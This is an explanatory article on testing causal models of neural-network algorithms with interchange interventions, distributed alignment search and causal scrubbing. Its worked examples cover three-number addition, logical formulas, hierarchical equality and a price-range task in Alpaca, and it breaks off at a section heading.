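# Simple tasks for testing causal models of the algorithms that neural networks learn

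## What a causal model of a network is, and why simple tasks are used to test one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the procedures that trained neural networks follow to turn inputs into outputs. In one method, a researcher writes down a candidate procedure as a small causal model, picks a place inside the network that might represent one of the model's variables, changes the activations there, and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. Researchers have tried this mostly on toy tasks, such as adding a few numbers, judging whether two objects match, evaluating a logical formula, or choosing the verb form that fits a subject. These are simple tasks, usually with generated inputs, for which people know exactly what the right answer is and what the plausible ways of reaching it are.

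A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes on a new list. The layer's output for a given input is called its activations. Most of the language models in these experiments are transformers, which split their input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of numbers for each token position. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) liken it to an addressable memory, because different components can read from and write to different subspaces of it (sets of directions that can change while the rest stay fixed). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears often in this literature, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per position.

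Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of these numbers and overwrite any of them. A patient person could even step through every multiplication, which the Stanford AI Lab acknowledges, in an introduction to the method, would in one sense leave nothing to explain. But the same list of multiplications accounts for every behaviour of the network equally well, and it doesn't show whether the network adds the first two numbers before the third.

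### Algorithms written as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes input variables, which depend on no other variable, from output variables, which no other variable depends on. The rest are intermediate variables. The paper's main example is adding three numbers X, Y and Z. One algorithm computes the intermediate variable P = X + Y and then the output O = P + Z. Another computes P = Y + Z and then O = X + P.

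Because the variables have rules, we can ask what would happen if one of them took a value it would not normally take. The basic operation is an intervention, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as replacing a variable's rule with a constant. On the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the first algorithm gives P = 5 and O = 9. If P is fixed at 11, the output becomes 15, and X and Y no longer affect it.

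This matters because two algorithms can agree on every input and still differ under intervention. Take three true-or-false values a, b and c, and the formulas

(a and b) or c

(a or c) and (b or c)

The two formulas are logically equivalent because they give the same answer for all eight combinations of a, b and c. A network that computes one is therefore as accurate as a network that computes the other, and ordinary testing can't distinguish them. But their intermediate variables differ, since the first formula computes "a and b" while the second computes "a or c" and "b or c".

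An interchange intervention copies an internal value from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. Suppose only b is true in the base input, so both formulas give false, and only c is true in the source input. If the copied part of the network stores "a and b", the copied value is false and the output stays false. If it stores "a or c", the copied value is true, and the output changes to true because "b or c" is already true in the base run.

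Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, tested this pair of formulas on GPT-2 small. In their version, a, b and c stand for comparisons between tokens, such as whether the second token equals the fourth. The training data contained only inputs and final answers, so the network could have learned either computation. They found a place in layer 7 where they could swap values of "a and b" with almost perfect results, and concluded that the network computes the first formula.

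### Reading a quantity and changing it

Before interventions became common, researchers usually looked for an intermediate variable by training a classifier, called a probe, to read it from the activations. If the probe can recover "a and b" from layer 7, then layer 7 carries that information, but later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could decode the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond used the word.

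Geiger, Richardson and Potts took the first step toward the alternative in 2020, when they introduced interchange interventions on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned these interventions into a general procedure: state a causal model, search for an alignment (a pairing of its variables with places in the network), and verify the alignment by interchange interventions. The paper explains the procedure with an imaginary network that adds three numbers. Pîslar and colleagues later ran that experiment with a real network.

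The 2021 paper also proves with a small example that probes can mislead. Its network takes three numbers i, j and k and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k respectively. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output, and overwriting the first does not change it. Yet a probe on the first unit reads i + j without error and a probe on the third reads k. These results seem to fully support the false hypothesis that the network adds i and j and then adds k.

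The problem is not limited to hand-built networks. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues found the gap in BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, after training it on sentences built from quantifiers and negations. Probes could read the relation between two object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined, but interventions identified only a few locations where that relation affected the answer.

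More recent work finds the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses in larger models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials that a language model got wrong. In one condition, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among about 50 candidates. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that distinguishes true from false in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split it into features. Deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

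*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two further reasons to distrust probes. A probe may detect something that is only correlated with the target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens covering the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from these tokens, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

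Millière and Buckner use the interventionist account of causation to explain why changing a quantity can settle questions that reading it cannot. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. The crudest intervention is to delete some activations and see what breaks. That shows the activations matter, but networks tend to spread several quantities over the same units, so a deletion damages more than its target and the result is hard to interpret. Copying in a value from another input is more informative because the causal model predicts the exact output. Getting the predicted 15 instead of 9 after setting P to 11 is much better evidence than merely getting something other than 9. It is still evidence about a particular hypothesis, and if a swap changes the output in an unpredicted way, it remains unclear what the swapped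 activations were carrying.

### What toy tasks make possible, and what they cost

Simple tasks are useful for testing causal models because a researcher can quickly write out the candidate models, which nobody could do for a task like writing a polite letter. For adding three numbers, Pîslar and colleagues reasoned that at any given layer GPT-2 small might have summed nothing yet, summed one of the three possible pairs, or finished. That gave them seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable, which was one of the three numbers, one of the three pair sums, or the full total.

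The list is never complete, though. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps, and the network may be doing something that no one thought of. This is probably the biggest weakness of the whole approach, because if all of the researcher's hypotheses are wrong, the experiment produces mediocre scores and not the right answer. Li and colleagues can use the pattern of failures to suggest a missing variable, but they list their method's dependence on a given task and a given candidate as a main limitation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements, without a starting hypothesis.

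Testing a causal model also requires knowing what the network *should* output after an intervention. With X = 2, Y = 3 and P forced to 11, the run corresponds to no real input, so no dataset contains its answer. In arithmetic the rule still determines the answer, but free text usually has no such rule. If one could change the reviewer's opinion inside a model halfway through a film review, no single next sentence would be the correct one. But simple tasks only test quantities with exact definitions. Even the sentences in the 2021 BERT study came from a template with about a hundred possible words for each open slot, and an algorithm labeled them.

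Small input spaces also allow more thorough testing. The three-number task, with values from 1 to 10, has 1,000 possible inputs, and a logic task from the same paper has 64, so researchers can test every input and, in principle, every pair of base and source. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is why Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentence examples for a richer task in 2021, and they still had a million ordered pairs to run. Researchers can also balance the inputs they generate. Li and colleagues, for example, made each of a, b and c true half the time. But the choice of which inputs to generate also limits what the conclusion covers. And with only 64 inputs, a network could in principle memorise the answers, in which case there may be no algorithm to find.

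If a network makes mistakes on a task, a failed intervention might reflect a wrong hypothesis or just the network's errors. Toy tasks mostly remove this ambiguity. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small until it made no mistakes. Li and colleagues reached 99.7% accuracy and discarded the inputs their network got wrong, so that the remaining failures would reflect the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues also discarded the errors of their 2021 BERT model, which reached only about 88%. The drawback is that researchers train the network for the task, sometimes on nothing else, so the mechanism under study may exist only because of that training.

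The last advantage is that the experiments take little computing. Pîslar and colleagues could run about 250 searches, looking for seven variables at each of 12 layers with three subspace sizes. The 2021 study needed 154 experiments on BERT at an average of 1.15 hours each, or about 177 hours of computing, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Small models take little computing because they are unlike the models people mostly care about. Millière and Buckner warn that toy models may differ from large language models in architectural details, training objective and data as well as size, and Pîslar and colleagues call their two tasks proofs of concept.

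### Three kinds of trained network

Results on toy tasks come from networks produced in quite different ways, and people can easily quote a finding about one kind as if it held for another.

Some researchers train a small network from scratch on the task alone. Everything in such a network is there because of the task, which keeps experiments clean, but the network may store information in ways that a general-purpose model would not. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an example from Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and the symbol itself in the vector's direction, and no linear method can separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable stored non-linearly.

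Others fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning that they continue its training on the toy task. The GPT-2 small experiments on addition and logic did this. Because fine-tuning reshapes what the model learned in pretraining, it is hard to tell which of the two produced the variable that the experiment found. The BERT study is an extreme example, because its training data included labelled sentence fragments, one for each intermediate step of the causal model. Without them, test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. So when Geiger and colleagues later found those intermediate steps inside the network, it had been explicitly trained to compute them. That doesn't make the finding false, but it is weaker evidence about what networks learn without such training.

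The remaining option is to give a pretrained model the task in a prompt, without further training. This is closest to how models are ordinarily used, but the causal models tend to fit less well. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct a list of people filling containers with drinks and then asked who had filled which. The model answered correctly more than 98% of the time. They hypothesized that it finds the answer from the right item's position in the list, but swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, mostly those where the item was near the beginning or the end. In the fine-tuned logic network, by contrast, the swap of "a and b" was almost perfect. Because the tasks differ as well as the training, the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning alone explains the difference.

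## How a causal model is tested, step by step

Suppose a network adds three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, and a researcher suspects that it stores X + Y somewhere in its middle layers. To test this, the researcher makes the same change in the causal model and inside the network, then checks whether the two answers match.

### Working out the prediction on paper

The researcher first keeps only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's errors don't count against the hypothesis. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that if the base and source inputs are the same, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. After filtering, the result covers only the inputs that remain.

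The next step is to specify the causal model. If the location holds X + Y, the model is P = X + Y and O = P + Z. If it holds X alone, the model is P = X and O = P + Y + Z. If it holds the whole sum, the model is P = X + Y + Z and O = P.

In this example, the base input is (2, 3, 4) and the source input is (7, 4, 6). Without intervention, the network outputs 9 for the base and 17 for the source. In the model with P = X + Y, P is 5 on the base and 11 on the source. Replacing 5 with 11 and keeping Z = 4 from the base gives 15, which is not the correct answer for either input. The other hypotheses give different outputs, shown here with the predictions for a second source input, (5, 1, 7).

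| What the location holds | Prediction with source (7, 4, 6) | Prediction with source (5, 1, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 | 9 |
| X | 14 | 12 |
| Y | 10 | 7 |
| Z | 11 | 12 |
| X + Y | 15 | 10 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 10 |
| X + Z | 16 | 15 |
| X + Y + Z | 17 | 13 |

With (7, 4, 6), all eight predictions differ, so a single swap can tell these hypotheses apart. If the network answers 15, X + Y is the only hypothesis in the table that fits. If it still answers 9, the swapped activations had no effect on the answer for this pair.

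The source (5, 1, 7) is a poor choice because it can't separate the model with X + Y, which predicts 6 + 4 = 10, from the model with Y + Z, which predicts 2 + 8 = 10. It can't separate X from Z either. The prediction is always the base total plus the change in whichever numbers the swap carries over, and going from (2, 3, 4) to (5, 1, 7) changes X and Z by 3 each, so swapping either one gives the same prediction. Going to (7, 4, 6) changes X by 5, Y by 1 and Z by 2, and no two combinations of these changes have the same total.

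Pairs of inputs that don't distinguish between causal models are easy to choose by accident. When Geiger and colleagues explained the procedure in 2021, they used (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, and correctly computed that swapping in the source's value of x + y should give 12. But each number is 3 higher in the source than in the base, so swapping in y + z or x + z should also give 12. This doesn't invalidate their argument, because they require the network and the causal model to agree on every pair of inputs, and the three swaps should give different results on some other pairs.

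If the researcher draws both inputs at random, the hypotheses X + Y and Y + Z make the same prediction for 6.7% of ordered pairs, because X and Z change by the same amount between the two inputs. X and X + Y make the same prediction for 10% of pairs, because Y is the same in both inputs. So a wrong hypothesis about the sum should score somewhat above zero, because some of its predictions can be right by coincidence.

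Other pairs are flawed because the causal model predicts no change. With the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (4, 1, 9), X + Y is 5 in both, so the prediction stays at 9 and a location the network doesn't use passes the test. The 2021 paper calls a pair *impactful* if the swap changes the causal model's output. Pairs that aren't impactful can still reveal a swap that changes the network's output when it shouldn't, but they can't show that the location matters.

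A causal model with two intermediate variables allows a stricter test with two source inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks one location holds X + Y and another holds Z. The researcher can take X + Y from the run on (7, 4, 6) and Z from the run on (1, 1, 9), put both into the run on (2, 3, 4), and expect an output of 11 + 9 = 20. If each swap works alone but the two fail together, the locations aren't as separate as the causal model requires.

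### Constructive abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

To state the test exactly, call the network N and the causal model C. Let V be the intermediate variable and L the location in the network that might hold it. Write b for the base input and s for the source input. Then C(b; V ← s) is the causal model's output on b when V has the value it takes on s, and N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on b when the activations at L are those from its run on s. These are the two interchange interventions, and the test asks whether

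N(b; L ← s) = C(b; V ← s)

In the example, the right-hand side is 15, and the researcher has to run the network to find out the left-hand side.

If the equation holds for every base and source, and a matching equation holds for every other variable, the causal model is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* also covers interventions other than copying. It starts from an alignment with two parts. One part gives each variable of the causal model its own group of the network's values, with no overlap between groups, and leaves any remaining values out. The other part is a function for each group that translates its numbers into a value of the variable. Together these functions form a map τ from a state of the whole network to a state of the whole causal model. The definition requires that, for every input b and every intervention i on the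 network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the causal model,

τ(state of N on b after i) = state of C on τ(b) after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the causal model's terms should give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model.

Nobody knows in advance which activations stand for "11", so Geiger and colleagues define the function for the intermediate variable using real inputs. The causal model gives P = 11 on (7, 4, 6), so whatever activations the network has at L on that input count as meaning 11. If two inputs with different values of X + Y produced identical activations at L, the same activations would have two meanings, and the abstraction would fail for that alignment. Activations that no input produces have no translation. A researcher could write arbitrary numbers into L and watch the output change, but the causal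 model would make no prediction about the result, so the standard test copies activations from another run.

Constructive abstraction is all or nothing, and a trained network will rarely satisfy it exactly. The usual substitute is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

IIA = (number of pairs in D with N(b; L ← s) = C(b; V ← s)) / (number of pairs in D)

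Here D is the set of base and source pairs that the researcher tests. IIA depends on D as well as on the network and the alignment, and filling D with pairs whose predicted answer doesn't change can raise it. IIA also treats all wrong answers alike. If the prediction is 15, answers of 14 and 3 count the same, although 14 would suggest that the location holds X. *Causal Abstraction* presents IIA as one of a family of measures that differ in how they score the distance between two outcomes, how often they draw each intervention, and how they combine the scores. An earlier proposal, for example, takes the largest distance over all interventions instead of an average.

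### Finding the right direction in the network

So far the location L has been a fixed set of neurons. The early studies tried many such sets and kept the best. The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of neurons, and there are already about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. The right set also may not exist, because the network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

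Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two true-or-false inputs p and q, coded as 1 and 0, and decides whether both are true. It has two neurons, H1 and H2, and an output O:

H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The network answers "true" if O is above zero. Its values on the four possible inputs are as follows.

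| p, q | H1 | H2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

All four answers are right. Now suppose we hypothesize that H1 holds p. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the causal model changes p from false to true and predicts the answer "true". In the network, the swap replaces H1 = −0.34 with 0.60 and leaves H2 at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false". Swapping H2 instead gives −0.34 + 1.28 − 1.8 = −0.86, and the answer is still "false", so neither neuron holds p.

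A probe would not have revealed the problem. H1 is above 0.5 exactly when p is true, so a probe could predict p from H1 without error. But H1 also carries some information about q, and swapping H1 transfers that information too.

The weights are those of a rotation by 20 degrees (0.94 and 0.34 are its cosine and sine), so rotating the other way separates the two inputs again. The new coordinates are

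Y1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2

Y2 = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2

On every input, Y1 equals p and Y2 equals q. The base (0, 1) has Y1 = 0 and the source (1, 1) has Y1 = 1. Replacing only the base's Y1 with the source's value and rotating back gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, so O = 0.08 and the network answers "true", as predicted. The network does encode the variable, in a direction that lies along neither neuron.

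In this example the angle is known because Geiger and colleagues built the network. In a trained network somebody has to find it, usually among hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, finds it by gradient descent, the method that trains networks in the first place. The researcher chooses a layer and token positions, whose activations form a vector h of n numbers, and also chooses k, the number of dimensions to swap. DAS then looks for a matrix R with n rows and k columns. Each column is a direction of length 1, and all the columns are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying h by the transpose Rᵀ gives its k coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those by R turns them back into a vector of n numbers. The swap is therefore

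new h = h(b) − RRᵀh(b) + RRᵀh(s)

which takes the base activation, removes the part that lies in the subspace, and adds the corresponding part of the source activation. Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its base value. The 2023 paper describes the same operation with a full n-by-n orthogonal matrix, which rotates the whole vector, swaps k of the new coordinates and rotates back. In the two-neuron example, k is 1 and R is the single column (0.94, 0.34).

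Training begins with some initial R and a large set of base and source pairs. For each pair, the causal model supplies the answer it predicts after the swap, such as 15 for (2, 3, 4) and (7, 4, 6). The network runs on both inputs with the swap in place and gives a probability to each possible answer. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability of the predicted answer:

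loss = − sum over pairs of log(probability that N gives to C(b; V ← s) after the swap)

A probability of 0.9 for 15 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the total loss. A constraint keeps R's columns perpendicular and of length 1, so R can rotate activations but can't stretch them.

Gradient descent changes only R. The network's weights stay frozen, so training can't change the network to fit the hypothesis, and the causal model's rules stay fixed too. Researchers choose the layer, the positions and k themselves, and run DAS again for each combination they want to try. One run on a small network took Geiger and colleagues 502 seconds, whereas they estimated that checking every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds. The result can depend on where R starts, so they ran each search from three random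 starting points and kept the best result.

DAS still needs a hypothesis because its training labels come from the causal model. It also assumes that a rotation is enough. Geiger and colleagues note that the method would still make sense if an invertible non-linear function replaced the rotation, though this would create other problems.

### What a score means

A high IIA means little unless we know what an empty hypothesis would score on the same pairs. The two-neuron network illustrates this with only 16 pairs to work through. Swapping H1, which mixes p with some of q, gives the predicted answer for 15 of them, an IIA of about 94%, even though the alignment is wrong. Swapping something the network doesn't use at all would give the predicted answer for 12, or 75%, because most swaps of p shouldn't change whether both inputs are true. On the four impactful pairs, where the swap should change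 the answer, the unused location scores 0%, H1 scores 75% and the rotated direction scores 100%.

Even a perfect score doesn't identify the direction exactly. In this network, swapping along any direction tilted by between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the predicted answer on all 16 pairs, although the direction the weights use is tilted by 20 degrees. The output is only true or false, so small errors in the direction don't change it. A task with more possible answers, such as a sum, would reveal smaller errors.

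For yes-or-no tasks, researchers can balance the pairs so that half of the predicted answers are "yes" and guessing scores 50%. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023, then checked whether DAS could beat 50% on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. It couldn't when the hidden layer was small, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. They concluded that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That seems fair for the small networks, but the result for the large ones means that a search with enough dimensions can find some directions that push an untrained network toward the wanted answers. The obvious precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores.

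The number of swapped dimensions, k, matters for a similar reason. If k is too small, the subspace may not have room for the variable. A sum of two numbers from 1 to 10 has 19 possible values, which a network could store along a single line or spread over many directions. If k is too large, the search has a lot of freedom in choosing R. In the three-number experiment by Pîslar and colleagues, the location covered six token positions with 768 numbers each, so with k = 256, R has about 1.2 million entries, for a task with 1,000 inputs. They got similar results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, which is some evidence that the results didn't depend on the largest setting. When k equals n, RRᵀ leaves every vector unchanged, so the swap copies the whole activation whatever R is.

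In one causal model, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, P is the whole sum. This model predicts that the network will give the source's answer after the swap, 17 in the example. That will happen wherever the swap copies all the network's information about the input, even if the network hasn't finished adding. If the location still holds 7, 4 and 6 separately, copying all three also gives 17. The trivial model can therefore score 100% at any layer, as it did in GPT-2 small, but the score doesn't show how the network adds.

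The same ambiguity affects X + Y, though people notice it less. A location that holds 7 and 4 separately, without their sum, also gives 15 when the swap carries both. A perfect score for X + Y therefore shows that the location holds enough to supply the sum, but not whether the network has computed the sum there. Geiger and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by running DAS again inside the subspace found by the first run. They held the first rotation fixed and trained another to look for one of the inputs, using half of the dimensions. For the sum, this would mean searching the X + Y subspace for a smaller part that holds X alone, so that swapping it gives 14. If such a part exists, the network has probably stored the inputs and not their sum. A failed search strengthens the case that the network computed the sum, but is never conclusive.

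DAS trains on pairs of inputs, so it should be scored on pairs it hasn't trained on. For one of its tasks, the 2023 paper used 640,000 pairs for training and set aside 19,200 for testing, but the scores in its main tables are the best of three runs on the training pairs. The difference may be small, because there are so many pairs and DAS can adjust only a rotation, but readers can't check this from the tables. On a task with 1,000 inputs, even a new pair usually consists of two inputs that have both appeared in other training pairs. A stricter test would keep some inputs out of training altogether, both as base and as source.

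Scores in the middle are the hardest to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a causal model is mostly right or could be completely misleading when 70% of swaps succeed. The answer depends on which swaps fail. Suppose the network follows the causal model perfectly on some inputs and does something else on the rest, and a swap succeeds only if both inputs belong to the first group. An IIA of 70% then means that the causal model is right for about 84% of inputs, since 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. But if the failures are scattered at random over all pairs, it would be hard to find even 20 inputs out of 1,000 among which every swap works, and the causal model wouldn't properly describe any sizeable part of the task. And if a location the network doesn't use would score 75%, as in the two-neuron network, then 70% is below that baseline and doesn't support the causal model.

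The 2021 study used a measure that does separate these cases. Geiger and colleagues treated each input as a point and joined two points if the swap worked in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every point is joined to every other and at least one pair is impactful. The causal model holds without exception within that group. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same group. That objection seems right for networks with a little noise, but the average hides where the failures are. Reporting which inputs failed and which wrong answers the network gave helps show where the model fails. If most of the failures for X + Y match the prediction for X alone, the network has probably not yet added Y on those inputs.

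### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a related test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also replaces activations with ones from other inputs, but chooses them so that the answer should stay the same. Suppose the hypothesis is that one location holds X + Y, another holds Z, and nothing else matters. On the base input (2, 3, 4), the researcher fills the first location with activations from a random input that also has X + Y = 5, such as (1, 4, 9), and the second with activations from a random input that also has Z = 4, such as (8, 2, 4). All other parts get activations from inputs chosen with no restriction. The procedure repeats this for the earlier layers that feed each part, until it has intervened on every connection in the network. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 9. The score is the share of its original performance that the network keeps.

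Scrubbing is demanding in one respect, because it disturbs the whole network at once, whereas an interchange intervention at a single location leaves the rest of the network as it was. If the answer depends on something the hypothesis leaves out, performance should drop. But Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the causal model only to pick the replacement inputs and never intervenes on the causal model itself. It tests whether the proposed parts are enough to preserve the behaviour, so the expected answer is always the one the network should have given anyway, never a new one like 15.

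## Equality and comparison tasks

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four objects w, x, y and z and must determine whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is "yes" if both pairs match (AABB) or neither does (ABCD), and "no" if only one does (ABCC).

The task comes from psychology. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers such as David Premack and Roger Thompson tested whether chimpanzees could match pairs of objects by the relation inside each pair. An animal that sees AA, for example, has to choose BB over CD. AA and BB have no object in common, so picking the pair that looks most similar doesn't help. Developmental psychologists have used similar tasks with infants and young children. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues made hierarchical equality the first test of DAS. They wanted to know whether a trained network judges each pair and then compares the two judgements, as cognitive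 scientists widely assume people do.

### Three causal models of hierarchical equality

The study compared three causal models that all solve the task without error. The first has two intermediate variables, whether w = x and whether y = z. The second has only whether w = x, and its final step uses y and z directly. The third has only a copy of w, so nearly all of the computation happens in the final step.

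A well-chosen swap can distinguish the last two. For example, the base input can be AABB and the source input CCDE. The left pair matches in both, so copying the left equality changes nothing and the answer should stay "yes". Copying the first object turns the base into CABB, where only the right pair matches, so the answer should become "no".

The network had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Each object was a list of random numbers. Geiger and colleagues tested the network on objects it had never seen, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them, and it made no mistakes. They then ran DAS at each layer with several subspace sizes, including eight directions per variable for the 16-neuron network, and measured the IIA. Guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

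| Causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

So the first layer holds the two equalities, and by the second layer they are mostly no longer available as separate values, presumably because the network has begun to combine them. The first object is never available on its own, at least not in a linear subspace of this size. Smaller subspaces did nearly as well for the two equalities, with an IIA of 97% for two directions per variable and 88% for one. Results were similar for the 32-neuron network, which reached 99% in layer 1 with 16 directions per variable.

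The first two models in the table are compatible, because the left-equality model is a less detailed description of the same computation. If eight directions hold the left equality, the other eight hold the right one, and every swap works, then the first eight should also pass the test for the left equality alone. DAS found only 90% there, probably because its search got stuck, and in the 32-neuron network the best scores for the two models were equal. Only the first-object model conflicts with the other two, and it failed.

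### Why searching over neurons failed

Geiger and colleagues also searched for the variables with the older method, which tries blocks of neighbouring neurons without rotation. For the two equalities, this search reached only 60% in layer 1. They then replaced the rotation DAS had learned with the nearest assignment of whole neurons to variables, which reached 73%. The search had missed this assignment because it tried only neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. Since 73% is still far from 100%, the main problem was the restriction to whole neurons.

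A network small enough to work through by hand shows part of the reason. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues built one for the same task with objects that are just 0 or 1. Two of the neurons in its first layer compute

H1 = max(0, w − x)

H2 = max(0, x − w)

If w and x match, H1 and H2 are both zero. If w is 1 and x is 0, the pair (H1, H2) is (1, 0), and in the opposite case it is (0, 1). The two neurons therefore represent the left equality together. Swapping both works every time, because the rest of the network depends only on whether each pair of inputs matches. Swapping H1 alone can fail. With w = 0 and x = 1 in the base and a matching pair in the source, the swap should turn a mismatch into a match, but H1 is zero in both runs, so nothing changes.

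In that network, a researcher could still find the right pair of neurons by trying every pair. But nothing in training makes a network keep its variables in separate groups of neurons. If a neuron responds to both pairs of inputs, swapping its value disturbs both equalities, and separating them requires a rotation.

### Equality or a copy of the objects?

To check that the left-equality subspace doesn't simply store w and x, Geiger and colleagues searched inside it for a smaller part that holds w alone. The best result was 51%, about chance. They concluded that the network represents the relation and not the objects in it.

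The same check gave the opposite result on their second task. They had fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9, DAS found a subspace that appeared to encode whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But part of that subspace encoded the first word alone, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Both experiments had given a perfect score for an abstract relation, and only the second search showed that the two results were different.

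The subspace may hold more than a yes-or-no value, even in the equality network. In the hand-built network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean "no match" but also indicate which of the two numbers is larger. A later re-run of the task with non-linear maps showed that the contrast between the causal models also depends on searching only linear subspaces.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

The equality network learned only one task. In the same year, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, without training it further. Stanford researchers had made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Alpaca is small and outdated by today's standards, but at the time most work of this kind was on small networks trained specifically for the task being studied.

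The prompt told Alpaca to say "yes" if an item costs between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. For example, if the bounds are 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, the right answer is "yes" for 3.50 and "no" for 9.50. All amounts lay between 0.00 and 9.99, and the two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Even so, it answered only 85% of the prompts correctly.

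Wu and colleagues wrote down four causal models. The first has a single yes-or-no variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. The second adds another for whether the price is below the upper bound. The third computes the midpoint between the bounds and checks whether the price is within half the bracket's width of that midpoint. The fourth stores the two bounds as a unit and compares the price with them at the end.

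Suppose the base has the bounds 2.00 and 6.00 and the price 1.00, and the source has the bounds 3.00 and 7.00 and the price 8.00. The right answer is "no" for both, but the base price fails only the lower-bound check, which the source price passes. If the swap copies only the result of that check from the source, the base passes both checks and the answer should become "yes". Copying the source's midpoint or bounds leaves the answer at "no", since 1.00 is below both lower bounds. Because both original answers are "no", a "yes" would be hard to explain as one of them carried over.

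| Causal model | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Above the lower bound | 90% |
| Above the lower bound, below the upper bound | 86% |
| Distance from the midpoint | 70% |
| Bounds stored as a unit | 72% |

With random directions instead of learned ones, the first two models score about 50% and the last two about 60%. So the midpoint and stored-bounds models gain little from learning the directions, whereas both boundary-check models do well. Again, the results don't clearly favor either of those two, because a network that checks both bounds also checks the lower one. Wu and colleagues attribute the two-variable model's slightly lower score to the difficulty of finding two subspaces at once.

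To find roughly where the checks happen, they searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. IIA was high around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price. It dropped at the next few tokens and was high again in later layers at the final token, where the model produces its answer. This pattern suggests that Alpaca finishes the checks just after reading the price and later copies the result to the final token.

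### Learning the size of the subspace

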